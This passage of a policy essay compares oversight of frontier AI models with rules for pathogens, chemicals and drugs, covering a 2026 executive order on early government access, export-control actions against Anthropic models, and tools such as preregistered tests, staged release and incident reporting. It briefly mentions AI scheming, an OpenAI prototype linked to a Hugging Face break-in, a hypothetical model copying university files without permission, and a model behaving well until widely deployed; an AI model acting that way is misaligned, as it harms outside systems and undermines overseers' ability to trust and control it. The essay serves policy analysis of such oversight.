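| Dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus | Possessing or using them | Register with the Department of Health and Human Services, submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and pass a security assessment |
| New chemicals, in small quantities | Research | Assess the health risks and tell everyone who may be exposed, including staff |
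| New chemicals | Test marketing to a limited group | Convince the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the risk is not unreasonable |
| New pesticides | Testing before sale | Get an experimental use permit from the EPA, using results from earlier safety tests |

The pathogen rules fit an unreleased AI model better than drug approval does, because a pathogen is dangerous as soon as someone has it, whether or not it is sold. The rules also make security a condition of doing the research. Similar rules for AI would have covered the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

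The test-marketing rules for chemicals suit the early public use of AI. An applicant must state the maximum quantity of the chemical, the maximum number of people who will receive it or be exposed to it, and how long the test will last, and must explain how the test differs from full commercial production. ChatGPT's "research preview" could not have met those terms because it was open-ended.

One large weakness of the comparison is that officials can put Ebola on a list because scientists already know what it does, while a lab may learn what a model can do only after building it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own safeguards, modelled on the levels for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Until such levels exist, a permit system would have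 to use a rough substitute such as computing power, which would require permits for some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies instead of asking for a permit law. They want each lab to test a model for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) before staff use it, and to limit which employees have access.

### The 2026 framework for early government access

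On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified test of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

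The law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* describes this as access up to 30 days before public release. The order refers instead to release to trusted partners, which may come before public release, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so the framework could also miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

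The 30 days were a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Under its own terms, the order also cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. The White House wrote on social media that overseeing models would chill free speech and innovation.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied inside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) quotes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The public lost access to both models. The government had used an export law to restrict internal deployment as well as sales. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open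 Questions* that the models returned on July 1.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, after the government asked it not to begin with a general release. The government had cleared a wide release by July 8. OpenAI cooperated but didn't think this kind of access process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that this amounts to licensing because a company can't treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that one president could secretly decide who gets a model first, for instance by naming one political party a trusted partner before an election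 and refusing the other.

The administration's best reply is to point to the text of its order, which does not require anyone to take part. Its legal power to force a company is also uncertain. Rozenshtein found the authority for the letter to Anthropic plausible, while an essay in the Harvard Law Review called the export rules a "strained fit". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that treating access to a model as an export was new. If a company challenged such an order and won, much of the pressure to cooperate might disappear.

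Conner is right about how the system worked in June and July. A company that needs the government's agreement before a general release is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, whatever term the order uses. But the system isn't approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because no public rule requires particular tests or links their results to the government's decision. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process "almost vibes-based" and said the government hadn't hired the experts it needed.

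Secrecy also removes much of the incentive to test more. A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants and can design its trials to produce it. The administration finished its AI framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still secret in mid-October. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that most lab employees have no security clearance and so can't learn how the system works. Some secrecy about cyber tests is reasonable because the details could help attackers, but that doesn't justify keeping the deadlines, the grounds for refusal and the way to appeal secret.

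### Five medical tools applied to one model

Suppose an American lab plans a model that can work alone for days on scientific problems. Training will start in February 2027, staff will begin using it in June, and the lab hopes to release it in September.

Under drug-style regulation, a lab would file its planned tests with a regulator before running them, along with the results that would make it stop. If it planned five safety tests and the model failed one, the lab couldn't quietly replace that test with an easier one and report that the model passed all five.

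Requiring labs to register their tests in advance could work now, because a regulator can record which tests a lab promised to run without knowing which test is best. It would need a law that covered models as well as companies, since New York's new register will list only developers. It would also need a size threshold, or labs would have to register thousands of small experiments. The regulator could keep sensitive tests confidential and publish only their number, dates and general subject until the model's release.

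In May, before staff used the model, an independent group would examine the test results and the plan for internal use. It could refuse permission, as an ethics board can. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, who agree to the risk, Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's cyber test, so the reviewers should include someone who represents outsiders whose systems the model might reach.

Labs could start outside review voluntarily, and OpenAI already lets some outside groups evaluate its models from inside the company. For the review to be binding, the reviewers would also need access to the model and its logs, pay that didn't depend on the lab's approval, and legal protection when they reported a problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes permanent examiners inside the companies, like those at large banks and nuclear plants. That would suit a model that changes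 every week better than a single review would, but the government would have to find and train the examiners.

Under staged exposure, the lab would give the model to more people only after each smaller group had used it safely. The table assumes that each user gives the model 20 tasks a day for ten working days, and that the model makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks.

| Stage | Users | Tasks | Expected serious mistakes | Chance of seeing at least one |
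|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 50 staff | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Wider internal use | 1,000 staff | 200,000 | 2 | 86% |
| Limited release | 50,000 customers | 10 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

The small trial would probably show no faults. Wider use by staff would probably reveal the problem before it reached customers, as long as someone was checking the model's work. Labs can stage releases this way today, and many already do something similar. To make it a real safeguard, they would have to set the number of users and the conditions for moving to the next stage in advance, as companies do when they test-market a chemical.

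Staged release works when each mistake is tolerable on its own. It wouldn't help much if the first mistake were a catastrophe, or if the model behaved well until it had wide access. Publishing the weights would have to come last, because the lab could never take them back.

The lab can already stop its own model, but the government has no clear power to order a halt. Congress could copy the FDA's clinical hold and its 30-day review period. If the lab filed its plan for staff to use the model on May 1, they could begin on May 31 unless the regulator objected for a reason listed in the law. That would limit the delay and let a regulator with few staff concentrate on the riskiest plans.

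This tool can't work properly until it has a statute, experts who can judge an objection, and a quick way to appeal to a court. The Center for American Progress also wants the government to disclose any order to restrict a model, and cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such rules. Export controls are a poor substitute because they govern who has access to a technology, not whether it is safe to use.

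**Incident reporting.** Of the five tools, reporting is the closest to working now. California already requires reports of critical safety incidents, and New York's law will be in force by July. But both laws set a high bar for what counts as serious. If the model copied a few files from a university's server without permission that month while working for a chemist at the lab, the lab might decide that the incident was not serious enough to report.

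Drug companies also report suspected side effects before anyone has proved that the drug caused them, which lets the FDA notice patterns across many patients. An AI regulator could spot patterns in the same way if labs reported near misses, used common categories and named the exact model version. It would also need to know how much people had used each version, because ten incidents in 1,000 tasks would be alarming, while ten in a billion might make the model one of the safest available. Carpenter and Ezell warn that medicine took decades to develop its reporting systems, which is a good reason to start collecting reports before there is agreement on how to use them.
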